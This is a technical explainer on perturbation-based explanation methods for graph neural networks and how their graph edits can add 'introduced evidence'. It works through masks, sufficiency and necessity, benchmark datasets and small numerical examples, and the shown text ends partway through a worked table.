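# Perturbation-based explanations for graph neural networks and the problem of introduced evidence

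## What a perturbation-based explanation of a graph prediction is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. Common examples are molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and social networks, with people as nodes and friendships as edges. Some GNNs classify a single node, for example by predicting which sport a person is likely to take up. Others classify a whole graph, for example by predicting whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria. Neither kind of prediction comes with a reason, so researchers have developed explainers, methods that take a trained GNN and one of its predictions and identify the edges, nodes or features on which the prediction depended.

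A perturbation-based explainer edits the graph, runs the trained GNN on the edited version, and treats the change in the prediction as a sign of what mattered. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX all work this way, though they produce their edits differently. This approach tests the network itself rather than a simplified copy, but an edit can add information that the original graph did not contain, and the explanation then partly describes the edit.

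### Graphs and message passing

A GNN receives a graph as two tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row for every node and holds the numbers that describe it, such as a code for the chemical element of an atom. Take a graph with four nodes, the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 3–4, and a single feature per node:

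$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each layer of a GNN performs one round of message passing, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break down into a message, an aggregation and an update:

$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{MSG}(h_i,h_j,r_{ij}),\qquad M_i=\mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}: j\in N(i)\}),\qquad h_i'=\mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i,h_i)$$

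Here $h_i$ is the current representation of node $i$ (at the start, its features), $r_{ij}$ is the kind of relation between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$. In a working GNN, the representations are long vectors and the functions contain trained weights. In the simplest version, each representation is a single number, the message is the neighbour's number, the aggregation is a sum, and the update adds that sum to the node's own number. Node 1 receives 1 from node 2 and 1 from node 3, so its value goes from 0 to 2. Node 2 ends the round at 1, and nodes 3 and 4 end it at 3. In a second round, which starts from these new values, node 1 goes to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6.

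To classify a node, the GNN passes that node's last representation to a small classifier. To classify a whole graph, it first combines the representations of all the nodes into one vector, for instance by taking their mean, maximum or sum.

### The computation graph

After one round, the value of node 1 depends only on nodes 1, 2 and 3, so changing the feature of node 4 from 2 to 2,000 would not affect it. Node 4 influences node 1 only in the second round, after its feature has passed into the representation of node 3. In general, a GNN with $L$ layers can carry a message across at most $L$ edges. The computation graph is the part of the input graph that can influence a given prediction. For a prediction about a node, it is the part of the graph within $L$ steps of that node.

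Ying and colleagues built their method on the observation that the computation graph, its features and the trained model fully determine the prediction, so a correct explanation must lie inside the computation graph. An explainer that reported the edge 3–4 as a reason for the one-round prediction at node 1 would be wrong.

In some architectures, an edge can affect a node's output even if no message sent along that edge reaches the node. In the graph convolutional network, each message has a weight that depends on the number of edges at the sending and receiving nodes (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). The edge 3–4 therefore changes the weight of the message from node 3 to node 1 even in a one-layer network, where nothing from node 4 reaches node 1.

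For a whole-graph prediction, the computation graph is the entire graph, and the explanation may consist of several disconnected pieces. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the subject calls for a connected explanation. In chemistry, for example, the explanation should be a functional group.

Subgraph explanations are also limited because a subgraph can contain only what is present, while some predictions depend on something being absent. Longa and colleagues use a benchmark in which a node's class depends on its distance from the nearest infected node. For a node at least three steps from any infection, they treat all the paths of up to two steps leading to it as the correct explanation. The network has to check all of these paths, so no small subgraph can express the reason for its prediction.

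### From a mask to an explanation

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure common to six perturbation-based explainers. The procedure centers on a mask, which assigns a number to each edge, node or feature to set how much of it the explainer keeps.

1. The explainer makes a mask $M$.
2. It applies the mask to the graph, usually by multiplying entry by entry, $A \odot M$. The result is the edited graph.
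3. It runs the GNN on the edited graph. The weights of the GNN stay fixed throughout.
4. It compares the new prediction with the original one.
5. It uses the comparison to improve the mask, and repeats from step 2.

The edges or nodes that the final mask keeps form the explanation subgraph, which the explainer reports as the reason for the prediction.

Step 2 requires a replacement value for whatever the explainer removes. Multiplying by a mask value of 0 implicitly sets this value to zero, but other explainers use different replacements. ZORRO, which selects nodes and features, fills the unselected ones with random noise. GraphMask, which drops edges separately in each layer of the GNN, replaces each dropped message with a learned vector.

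Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, which introduced PGExplainer, that a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ subsets of edges. A molecule with 30 bonds therefore has more than a billion candidates. How an explainer handles this many candidates depends largely on the type of mask it uses, and Yuan and colleagues distinguish three types.

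A discrete mask contains only 0s and 1s, so it selects an ordinary subgraph. In the four-node example with one round, a discrete mask that keeps the edge 1–2 and drops 1–3 gives node 1 a value of 1. Because an edge is either in or out, the explainer has no gradient to follow and has to search. ZORRO and Causal Screening, which selects edges, add the best-scoring item at each step, so they can end up with a set that is only locally optimal. SubgraphX prunes nodes and explores the subgraphs that remain. Strictly speaking, it has no mask, but Yuan and colleagues treat its pruning steps as discrete masks.

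A soft mask may contain any value between 0 and 1. A small change in a mask value produces a small change in the prediction, so the explainer can adjust all the values at once by gradient descent, as GNNExplainer does. With 0.9 on the edge 1–2 and 0.2 on 1–3, node 1 ends the round at 1.1, a value that no subgraph of the example can produce. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* that graphs with fractional edges also differ from the unweighted graphs on which GNNs train.

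PGExplainer uses a nearly discrete mask ("approximated discrete" in the survey). It samples the mask values so that most fall close to 0 or 1 while the gradient remains computable.

A soft mask has to be converted into a subgraph before anyone can read it. The usual method is to keep every edge whose mask value is above a chosen threshold and remove the rest. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the edge 1–2. The GNN gives node 1 a value of 1 on that subgraph, not the 1.1 that the explainer measured on the edited graph. The explanation subgraph therefore differs from the edited graph, and a good result on the edited graph does not guarantee one on the subgraph.

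### Sufficiency and necessity

"Mattering" can mean two things here. A part of the graph is sufficient if keeping it alone gives nearly the original prediction. It is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, write the two conditions, for a discrete edge mask $M$, a feature mask $F$ and an original prediction $\hat y$, as

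$$\text{sufficient:}\quad \arg\max_c P(c \mid A\odot M,\; X\odot F)=\hat y$$

$$\text{necessary:}\quad \arg\max_c P(c \mid A-A\odot M,\; X-X\odot F)\neq\hat y$$

The four-node graph shows that an edge can be sufficient or necessary without being both, depending on the classifier's threshold. Suppose the classifier labels node 1 positive when its value after one round is at least 1. The full graph gives 2, so the label is positive. The edge 1–2 alone gives 1, so it is sufficient. It is not necessary, because without it the edge 1–3 also gives 1. If the threshold is 2 instead, removing the edge 1–2 leaves a value of 1 and changes the label, so the edge is necessary. It is no longer sufficient, because alone it still gives only 1.

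Tan and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a molecule that a GNN classifies as mutagenic because of its nitrobenzene structure, a carbon ring with an NO₂ group attached. A search for a sufficient subgraph can return that structure plus stray edges from other rings, since the extra edges do not change the prediction. A search for a necessary subgraph can stop at three edges, because removing them breaks the structure, but those edges alone do not show what the structure was. The whole graph is also trivially sufficient, so any method that relies on sufficiency needs a limit or a penalty on size. Tan and colleagues' explainer, CF², optimises both conditions and penalises size.

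Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both motivate their methods by removal, where an edge is important if deleting it changes the prediction sharply. But both methods optimise the prediction on the part of the graph they keep, which is sufficiency. In the example with the lower bar, deleting either edge does not change the label, so neither would count as important by the removal test. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer could still justifiably report one of them.

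### Other families of explainer

Yuan and colleagues classify perturbation as one of four approaches to explaining individual predictions. Gradient-based methods use backpropagation to compute how sensitive the prediction is to a very small change in each input. Decomposition methods split the prediction score into parts and distribute them backwards, layer by layer, to the input. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour on examples close to the input and interpret that model. Perturbation-based methods edit the input and measure the resulting prediction.

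The survey distinguishes these from model-level methods, which describe what a GNN responds to in general. At the time it found only one, XGNN, which generates graphs that score highly for a chosen class.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) still uses the four groups, while Longa and colleagues add a fifth for methods that generate the explanation with a trained generative process. The boundaries between groups are not clear. Yuan and colleagues' survey classifies Class Activation Mapping, a method borrowed from image recognition, as a gradient method, while the two later papers classify it as a decomposition method. GNNExplainer also computes gradients, but it uses them to improve a mask, and it still measures the prediction on an edited graph.

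### The benchmark graphs

Explainers are hard to check because researchers rarely know why a GNN made a given prediction. Researchers commonly test them on synthetic graphs with a planted motif, a small pattern that determines the label and serves as the correct explanation. Yuan and colleagues call such motifs reasonable approximations of the truth, because a GNN may predict the right label without relying on the motif.

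Three of the standard benchmarks come from Ying and colleagues, and in each the GNN classifies the nodes of one large graph. BA-Shapes attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a Barabási–Albert graph and adds some random edges. A Barabási–Albert graph grows one node at a time, and new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The nodes in BA-Shapes fall into four classes: top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to a balanced binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids to the same kind of tree. In both, the GNN classifies each node as part of the tree or part of an attached motif.

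BA-2motifs, which Luo and colleagues added, consists of many small graphs. Half contain a house and half a five-node cycle, and this motif determines the graph's class. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so deleting that edge turns one class's motif into the other's. None of these four benchmarks has informative node features, so the GNN must rely on graph structure alone.

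| Benchmark | The GNN classifies | Motif | Size in the PGExplainer paper's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | nodes, 4 classes | five-node house | 1 graph, 700 nodes |
| Tree-Cycles | nodes, 2 classes | six-node cycle | 1 graph, 871 nodes |
| Tree-Grid | nodes, 2 classes | 3-by-3 grid | 1 graph, 1,231 nodes |
| BA-2motifs | graphs, 2 classes | house or five-node cycle | 1,000 graphs, 25,000 nodes |
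| MUTAG | graphs, 2 classes | none planted | 4,337 graphs, 131,488 nodes |

Some of these figures conflict with the written descriptions. The text of the PGExplainer paper gives BA-2motifs 800 graphs, a number that Yuan and colleagues repeat, but the paper's table gives 1,000. The data in circulation probably has 1,000 graphs, since the documentation for PyTorch Geometric, a GNN software library, gives that number for its `BA2MotifDataset`, which was copied from the official implementation. For Tree-Cycles, both method papers describe 80 cycles, but a binary tree of depth 8 has 511 nodes, so a total of 871 leaves room for only 60 six-node cycles. The total for Tree-Grid does fit 80 grids.

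Two molecule datasets go by the name MUTAG, and both record whether a compound causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers use the larger one, which has 4,337 molecules. *MAGE* (2024), a paper on model-level explanation, uses its other name, Mutagenicity, and lists an average of 30.32 atoms per molecule. The smaller dataset has 188 molecules, with an average of 17.93 atoms according to *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of graph datasets. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, counts 125 of them as highly mutagenic and 63 as weakly mutagenic or nonmutagenic. The GNNExplainer paper cites a 1991 paper by Debnath and others for its 4,337 molecules, but that paper is the source of the smaller dataset.

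The papers also disagree on the correct explanation for a mutagenic molecule. Ying and colleagues count it as a success when GNNExplainer highlights a carbon ring along with the NH₂ and NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues observe that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so they accept only the two groups as correct and count the ring as an error. They leave non-mutagenic molecules out of the scoring because these have no motif to find. Their answer would not work on the smaller dataset either, because all 188 of its molecules are nitro compounds and therefore contain an NO₂ group regardless of class.

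## Introduced evidence: how an edit can add information

The term "introduced evidence" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) built a method that marks the regions of an image a classifier relied on, and they had to choose what to put in place of removed regions. The usual options are to blur the region, paint it a single colour, fill it with noise or crop it away. Dabkowski and Gal argue that each of these gives the classifier something new to react to. Painting a region green may suggest grass, which can raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". That rise would reflect the green paint rather than the region underneath it.

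Introduced evidence is information that an edit adds to the input and that affects the prediction. In graphs, it can arise in three ways: a deletion can change the graph's meaning, a mask can produce numbers that no real graph contains, and a search can find masks that exploit peculiarities of the model.

### Masks on images

The simplest edit multiplies the image $X$ by a mask $M$, pixel by pixel:

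$$E = X \odot M$$

Wherever the mask is 0, the pixel in the edited image $E$ is also 0. The worst problems arise when the mask's values jump between neighbouring pixels. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat", and a mask that changes it so slightly that a person can barely see the difference, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. The mask removed almost nothing, so the lost prediction is not evidence that the removed part was important. The classifier failed because of the fine pattern that the mask added to the picture. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input with small changes designed to make a model fail.

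Their alternative is to blend the image with a second image $A$:

$$E = X \odot M + A \odot (1-M)$$

For a pixel with a brightness of 200, a mask value of 0.25 and an alternative brightness of 80, the result is 50 + 60 = 110. If $A$ is a heavily blurred copy of $X$, the mask can only control how much each point is blurred, which makes fine patterns harder to produce. But blur removes little evidence from a picture of a seashore or a mountain, because the scene is still recognisable when blurred. A random colour with added noise hides more, and a mask is harder to fit to it because it is unpredictable.

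Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce the masks. Because that network could have adapted to any fixed replacement, they drew a new replacement $A$ every time they applied a mask. Half the time $A$ was a blurred copy of the picture, and otherwise it was a random colour with noise. They report that this greatly improved the masks. They concede that adversarial patterns may still occur with a well-chosen replacement, so they also penalised differences between neighbouring mask values.

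### From pixels to edges

Yuan and colleagues apply this concern to graphs. They write that any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input graph, and that discrete masks avoid this because they introduce no new numerical values. They therefore conclude that GNNExplainer cannot avoid the problem, since its masks remain soft. They find that PGExplainer and GraphMask largely alleviate the problem and that ZORRO and Causal Screening do not suffer from it. They do not say whether it affects SubgraphX.

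Soft masks are also less natural in graphs than in images. A pixel at half brightness is still an ordinary pixel, but GNNs usually train on graphs without fractional edges.

However, the survey's version of the problem is narrower than the original. The green patch requires only a discrete mask, which either keeps each pixel or paints over it. Dabkowski and Gal also count cropping as an edit that introduces evidence, though it adds no new pixel values. ZORRO's mask contains only 0s and 1s, but ZORRO fills the unselected features with random noise, which adds new values.

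Deleting an edge has the same weakness. An adjacency matrix has no entry that means "unknown". A 0 means that two nodes have no edge between them, and the GNN's output depends on a 0 as much as on a 1. When the explainer sets an entry to 0 to hide an edge, the GNN receives a graph in which that edge does not exist. Features can have the same problem. In the four-node graph from the previous section, the features were 0, 1, 1 and 2. Setting the feature of node 2 to 0 gives it the same code as node 1, so if the codes stand for chemical elements, the edit has turned one atom into another.

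### The argument in steps

The general argument against reading a score directly from an edited graph has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explainer treats the GNN's output on the edited graph as a measure of what the mask kept or, in a test of necessity, of what it removed.
2. That output depends on everything in the edited graph.
3. An edit can put something into the edited graph that was not in the original.
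4. The output therefore mixes the effect of the kept part with the effect of the addition.

The second premise follows from how a GNN works, so the argument depends mainly on the third, which needs examples. The conclusion does not establish how large the added effect is or imply that the explanation is wrong. Explainers usually rank edges, and raising every candidate's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking becomes less accurate when some edits add more than others.

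### A six-node cycle

A small classifier makes the added effect easy to calculate. Suppose it receives connected graphs that are either trees, which contain no cycles, or single cycles, and that it computes

$$P(\text{tree})=\sigma\Big(\sum_v \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2-\deg(v)\big)-1\Big)$$

Here $\deg(v)$ is the number of edges at node $v$, or the sum of their weights if the edges are weighted. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the result into a probability. A one-layer GNN can compute this if every node sends a 1 to each of its neighbours. The rule works because a tree with two or more nodes has at least two ends (nodes with a single edge), each of which adds 1 to the sum, while a cycle has none.

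In a six-node cycle, every node has degree 2, so the sum is 0 and the probability of "tree" is $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. The classifier correctly labels the graph a cycle, but different edits change this result.

| Edit to the cycle | Sum over nodes | P(tree) | Edited graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.27 | a cycle |
| Delete one edge | 2 | 0.73 | six nodes in a row, which is a tree |
| Give every edge a weight of 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.55 | a cycle with fractional edges |
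| Give every edge a weight of 0.5 | 6 | 0.993 | a cycle with fractional edges |
| Delete every other edge | 6 | 0.993 | three separate pairs of nodes |

Deleting one edge creates two ends and raises the predicted probability of a tree to 0.73. The classifier now labels the graph a tree, which is correct because the deletion made it one.

Halving every edge weight raises the probability to 0.993, although the six edges still form a ring. Each node now has a total weight of 1, the same as a real end, so the classifier responds as if the graph had six ends. This numerical artefact makes the classifier more confident than it is on the real tree. Even a mask that keeps 90% of every edge's weight changes the label.

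A discrete mask removes this artefact because it does not allow fractional edges. But it can still delete an edge, which can also introduce evidence. The claim that discrete masks avoid introduced evidence therefore holds only for evidence in the form of new numerical values.

The last row shows a further limit, because a discrete mask can still produce a kind of graph that was absent from the training data. Deleting every other edge leaves three separate pairs of nodes. They don't form a cycle, and they don't form a tree either, because a tree has to be connected. Each node has a degree of 1, so the result is exactly the same 0.993.

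A test of necessity should measure the result of deleting an edge. Without the edge, the graph would be a tree, so the edge is necessary for the label "cycle". But this result concerns a hypothetical graph. The formula has no term that detects a cycle, and the original graph gets its label only because it has no ends. Deleting the edge creates two ends, which account for the entire change in the output. An explainer can therefore correctly report that the edge was necessary, but not that the edge gave the classifier positive evidence. The ranking is unaffected in this example, since deleting any of the six edges creates two ends.

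Tests of sufficiency can go wrong too. The model gives a row of six nodes a probability of 0.73 of being a tree. Setting every edge to half weight raises the sum from 2 to 7 and the probability to 0.998. An explainer searching for a mask that supports the label "tree" would therefore get a better score by weakening every edge, regardless of which edges mattered, and a penalty on mask size would also favor weaker edges.

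### Deletions that leave a different graph

Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms joined by single bonds, is a close chemical counterpart of the cycle. Deleting one of these bonds leaves a chain of six carbons. If the dataset omits hydrogen atoms, this chain is the graph of hexane, a different but real molecule. If the dataset includes them, the two end carbons have three bonds each instead of carbon's usual four, so the result is not a stable molecule. A change in the prediction may therefore reflect the properties of hexane or the GNN's response to an unstable structure.

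Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) also say in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that deleting an edge can produce chemically implausible molecules.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, describe a case in which deletion identifies the wrong edge as important. A GNN classifies graphs by whether they contain a clique, a group of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. They apply occlusion, which removes one part of the input at a time and records the change in the output. It ranks an edge outside the clique highest. Removing that edge splits the graph in two, and the GNN had trained only on connected graphs. Faber and colleagues suggest that the split probably disrupted the network's prediction.

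They also ran a larger test on 2,000 synthetic graphs, each a random tree with either cycles or cliques attached. Their GNN classified 99% of the test graphs correctly. They measured what share of the cycle or clique edges each explainer placed among its top-ranked edges. In this test, occlusion removed all the edges of one node at a time.

| Method | Cycle edges found | Clique edges found |
|---|---|---|
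| Random ranking | 41% | 58% |
| Occlusion | 39% | 86% |
| GNNExplainer | 43% | 73% |

Occlusion worked well for cliques but did no better than chance for cycles, possibly because some of its edits disrupt the graph more than others. Cutting all the edges at an inner node of a tree can break the graph into several pieces, whereas doing the same at a node on a cycle usually detaches only that node. If fragmentation affects the GNN's output, occlusion will overrate the tree. The experiment does not isolate this cause, and the GNN may also have recognised cycles without relying on all of their edges.

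A deletion can also produce a label that is certainly false. In *D4Explainer*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) examine CF-GNNExplainer, which removes edges until the prediction changes, on a dataset of graphs labelled "tree" or "cycle". After it removes edges from a tree, the GNN can predict "cycle" with high probability, even though removing edges from a tree cannot create a cycle. They attribute the prediction to the unfamiliar form of the edited graph. The example shows that deletions alone can introduce false evidence, though it does not measure how often this happens.

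### Numbers that the original graph did not contain

Fractional edges are the clearest source of numerical artefacts, and some of their effect should disappear when an explainer converts its mask into an ordinary subgraph. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested whether the label stays the same after this conversion on BA-Shapes, a benchmark with planted house-shaped motifs. The label changed in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer, 39% for CF-GNNExplainer and 18% for PGExplainer. For nodes at the top of a house, it changed in 66% of GNNExplainer's six-edge explanations.

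In those cases, the reported subgraph does not support the prediction it is meant to explain. The figures do not measure introduced evidence alone, because the conversion also discards edges with low mask values that the GNN may have needed. Still, PGExplainer's nearly discrete masks did hardly any better than GNNExplainer's soft ones, which gives little support to the survey's view that nearly discrete masks largely alleviate the problem.

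Deletion can also change numbers that the mask does not directly alter, such as the message weights in a graph convolutional network. Averaging has a similar effect. Suppose a node averages three incoming messages with the values 9, 3 and 0. The average is 4, and the first message contributes 3 of it. If an explainer deletes the other two edges, the average becomes 9, so the remaining message contributes three times as much as before.

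Di Mauro and colleagues contrast this edit with message suppression, which sets the removed messages to zero but keeps the original weights. In the same example, suppression gives 9/3 = 3, which is what the remaining message contributed in the original graph. That message would therefore receive a different importance under each edit, although both edits could be called "removing an edge".

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two edits give the same output whenever two conditions hold. Adding a zero message must not change the aggregation, and a message's weight must not depend on which other edges exist. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums its messages without weighting them, meets both conditions, as does the six-node example. To show that the edits can differ when the conditions fail, they tried removing every possible set of edges from a small graph, using untrained networks,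 and recorded the largest gap between the two edits' outputs before these were converted into probabilities.

| Type of GNN | How it combines messages | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | unweighted sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE | sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE | mean | 0.410 |
| Graph convolutional network | sum weighted by node degrees | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | sum weighted by learned attention | 0.715 |

Gaps like these can occur, but their sizes may be different in trained networks. Neither edit is neutral. Deletion gives the GNN's output for the smaller graph, with all its weights recalculated, while suppression combines messages and weights in a way that may never have occurred in training. Di Mauro and colleagues conclude that the choice between them depends on whether the question is about the absence of a relation or the message it carries.

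The same difficulty led to GraphMask's replacement vectors. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov introduced GraphMask in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). They observe that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when a node has few. An edge may then seem important only because removing it upsets the weighting. GraphMask replaces the edge's message with a learned vector, so the edge is still counted but its original message is hidden.

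Discrete masks are also limited when the original edges are weighted. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), the GNN uses attention to weight each agent's influence on another. GraphMask, which uses hard binary masks, gave less faithful explanations than the other two methods compared, GNNExplainer and a method that reads the attention weights directly. Training the GNN to concentrate its attention on fewer agents narrowed the gap but did not close it. The paper attributes the result to the limits of what a binary mask can represent. The case for discrete masks is therefore strongest for unweighted graphs, where 0 and 1 are the only natural values.

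### Masks that a search fits to the model

The mask that destroyed the "tabby cat" prediction came from a search for a mask with that effect. Explainers also search for masks with a particular effect on the output, so they can find similar patterns by accident. Dabkowski and Gal found that optimising a separate mask for each picture makes the mask overfit to that picture. They preferred to train one network to produce masks for many pictures, because such a network cannot easily form an arbitrary pattern for each one. They acknowledged that it could still learn adversarial masks in principle.

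*GIN-Graph*, a 2025 paper on model-level explanation, shows two meaningless generated graphs that a GNN assigns to the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG with nearly 100% probability. Their internal representations also have a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the class average. A high probability and a typical representation were therefore not enough to exclude invalid molecules. A mask can only reduce or remove parts of an existing graph, so it has less freedom than a graph generator, but many combinations are still possible.

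Search can mislead even when the masks are discrete and the network makes no mistakes. Schlichtkrull and colleagues showed this with star-shaped graphs, in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each have one coloured edge to a central node. The GNN had to decide whether one colour, say black, had more edges than another, say blue. It classified every example correctly, which required counting all the black and blue edges, so those edges are the correct explanation.

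Suppose a GNN predicts whether a graph has more black edges or more blue ones, and the graph has five black and four blue. Erasure search, which looks for the largest set of edges it can delete without changing the prediction, can delete every edge except one black one, and the prediction is still "more black". The remaining graph is valid, and the GNN classifies it correctly, but the search has turned a close comparison into a trivial one. The absence of blue edges is new evidence that the original graph did not contain.

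On average, erasure search recovered 16.7% of the relevant edges, and GNNExplainer recovered 16.8%. GraphMask recovered 26.2% when it optimised a separate mask for each graph. When it learned one rule from many graphs and applied that rule to new ones, it recovered 100%, and 98.8% of the edges it kept were correct. At each layer, the rule selects edges using only information available there, not the final prediction, so it cannot tailor the mask to the answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call such tailoring hindsight bias. The task is artificial, but its correct explanation is unusually clear.

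A shared rule does not always prevent introduced evidence. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train one model to select features and another to make predictions from the selection. When the two are trained together, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. For example, it could keep the top left pixel of every cat picture and the top right pixel of every dog picture, and the predictor could then tell cats from dogs by the pixel's position alone. A perturbation-based explainer keeps the GNN's weights fixed, so the GNN cannot learn any such new code, but the explainer can still learn to produce patterns to which the GNN already responds.

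### Introduced evidence and distribution shift

Many of these cases involve distribution shift, a difference between the graphs a GNN was trained on and the edited graphs it is given. Distribution shift is a property of the inputs, so researchers can in principle detect it by comparing graphs without running the GNN, whereas introduced evidence is defined by its effect on the output. The two often occur together, as when half-weight edges raise the probability of "tree" to 0.993, but either can occur without the other.

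Deleting one edge from the six-node cycle leaves a row of six nodes. If the training data includes such rows, the edit causes no distribution shift. It still introduces evidence, because the row has two ends that the cycle did not have, and these ends change the prediction.

For the opposite case, suppose each node in the cycle also has a colour code of 1 or 2, which the classifier ignores. A soft mask that multiplies every code by 0.3 produces the values 0.3 and 0.6, which appear in no training graph, but the probability of "tree" stays at exactly 0.27. The edit has introduced no evidence, because nothing it added affects the output.

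Faber and colleagues argue that explainers should use only graphs consistent with the training distribution, partly because explanations otherwise start to resemble adversarial attacks. This requirement would exclude the half-weight cycle and the three separate pairs, but it would allow the row of six nodes, so it would not remove the evidence that this edit introduces.

Meeting the requirement is also difficult in practice. *Beyond Edge Deletion*, a 2026 paper, examines explainers that look for a similar graph with a different label, again on a dataset of trees and cycles. In the paper's examples, its own explainer, XPlore, sometimes fails to turn a cycle into a graph that resembles the trees in the data. XPlore does better at turning trees into cycles, where the competing explainer RSGG has more trouble.

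## Soft masks and their optimisation: GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer fits a separate soft mask to each prediction it explains. Ying and colleagues derive the method from a question about ordinary subgraphs, but then use an approximation that introduces fractional edges. During the search for the mask, the GNN receives only graphs with such edges. Much of the method's vulnerability to introduced evidence comes from this approximation.

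### From mutual information to a loss

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$, with its node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the predicted label $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the GNN is about the label. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and $\ln 2=0.693$ when two classes are equally likely. The trained network stays fixed, so $H(Y)$ is the same for every choice of subgraph. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the conditional entropy:

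$$H(Y\mid G_S,X_S)=-\sum_c P(c\mid G_S,X_S)\,\ln P(c\mid G_S,X_S)$$

Ying and colleagues add that minimising the entropy in effect maximises the probability of the original prediction. That does not follow, because entropy is low whenever the GNN assigns a high probability to any label. Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a probability of 0.7 of being mutagenic. One subgraph raises this to 0.8 and has an entropy of 0.50. Another lowers it to 0.05 and has an entropy of 0.20, so the entropy criterion selects it even though it reverses the prediction.

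The loss that Ying and colleagues recommend for explaining a particular label $y$ avoids this problem by replacing the entropy with the cross-entropy for that label, $-\ln P(y\mid G_S,X_S)$. The two subgraphs now score 0.22 and 3.00, so minimising the loss selects the first. For explaining a prediction, $y$ is the label that the GNN predicted. Ying and colleagues also allow a different label, for users who want to know how to make the model predict it.

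A NeurIPS reviewer of Ying and colleagues' paper asked why mutual information was the right starting point. The loss used in practice retains little of it and measures sufficiency, as the negative log-probability of one label on the edited graph.

### One evaluation at an average graph

There are too many subgraphs to search, so instead of choosing one, Ying and colleagues give each edge an independent probability of being included. If three edges have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of drawing the subgraph that contains only the first is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. No edge's probability can exceed its entry in the original adjacency matrix, so the method can weaken edges but cannot add any.

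Treating edges as independent rules out some natural explanations. A reviewer of Ying and colleagues' paper gave the example of a prediction that needs either the edges a–b and b–c or the edges a–d and d–c. A distribution that chose each route half the time would give every edge a probability of 0.5. If the edges were independent with those probabilities, only 2 of the 16 equally likely outcomes would contain exactly one route and no other edges. To describe the explanation well, the optimiser has to keep one route and drop the other.

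The objective is now the average entropy over subgraphs drawn from this distribution $\mathcal G$. Computing it would require many runs of the GNN, so Ying and colleagues move the average inside:

$$\mathbb E_{G_S\sim\mathcal G}\,H(Y\mid G=G_S)\quad\longrightarrow\quad H\big(Y\mid G=\mathbb E_{\mathcal G}[G_S]\big)$$

The average graph weights each edge by its probability of being present, and these weights become the soft mask. Every edge is now always present, with its probability used as its strength, so the GNN runs once instead of many times.

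Ying and colleagues justify the step with Jensen's inequality, writing that if we assume convexity, the new expression is an upper bound on the old one. It is actually a lower bound, because for a convex function $f$, Jensen's inequality gives $f(\mathbb E[G])\le \mathbb E[f(G)]$, where the left side is the value at the average graph. This matters because minimising a lower bound can leave the true average high, whereas minimising an upper bound limits how high it can be.

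A GNN with two edges shows how wide the gap can be. Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights of the edges, and let the probability of the predicted label be

$$p=0.1+0.8\cdot\min(1,\,a+b)$$

Either edge alone brings $p$ to 0.9, and adding the other doesn't change it. The loss $-\ln p$ is convex in $a$ and $b$, so this example meets the paper's assumption. With both probabilities at 0.5, the four possible subgraphs are equally likely.

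| Graph | $p$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither edge | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| First edge only | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Second edge only | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Both edges | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Mean over the four subgraphs | | 0.655 |
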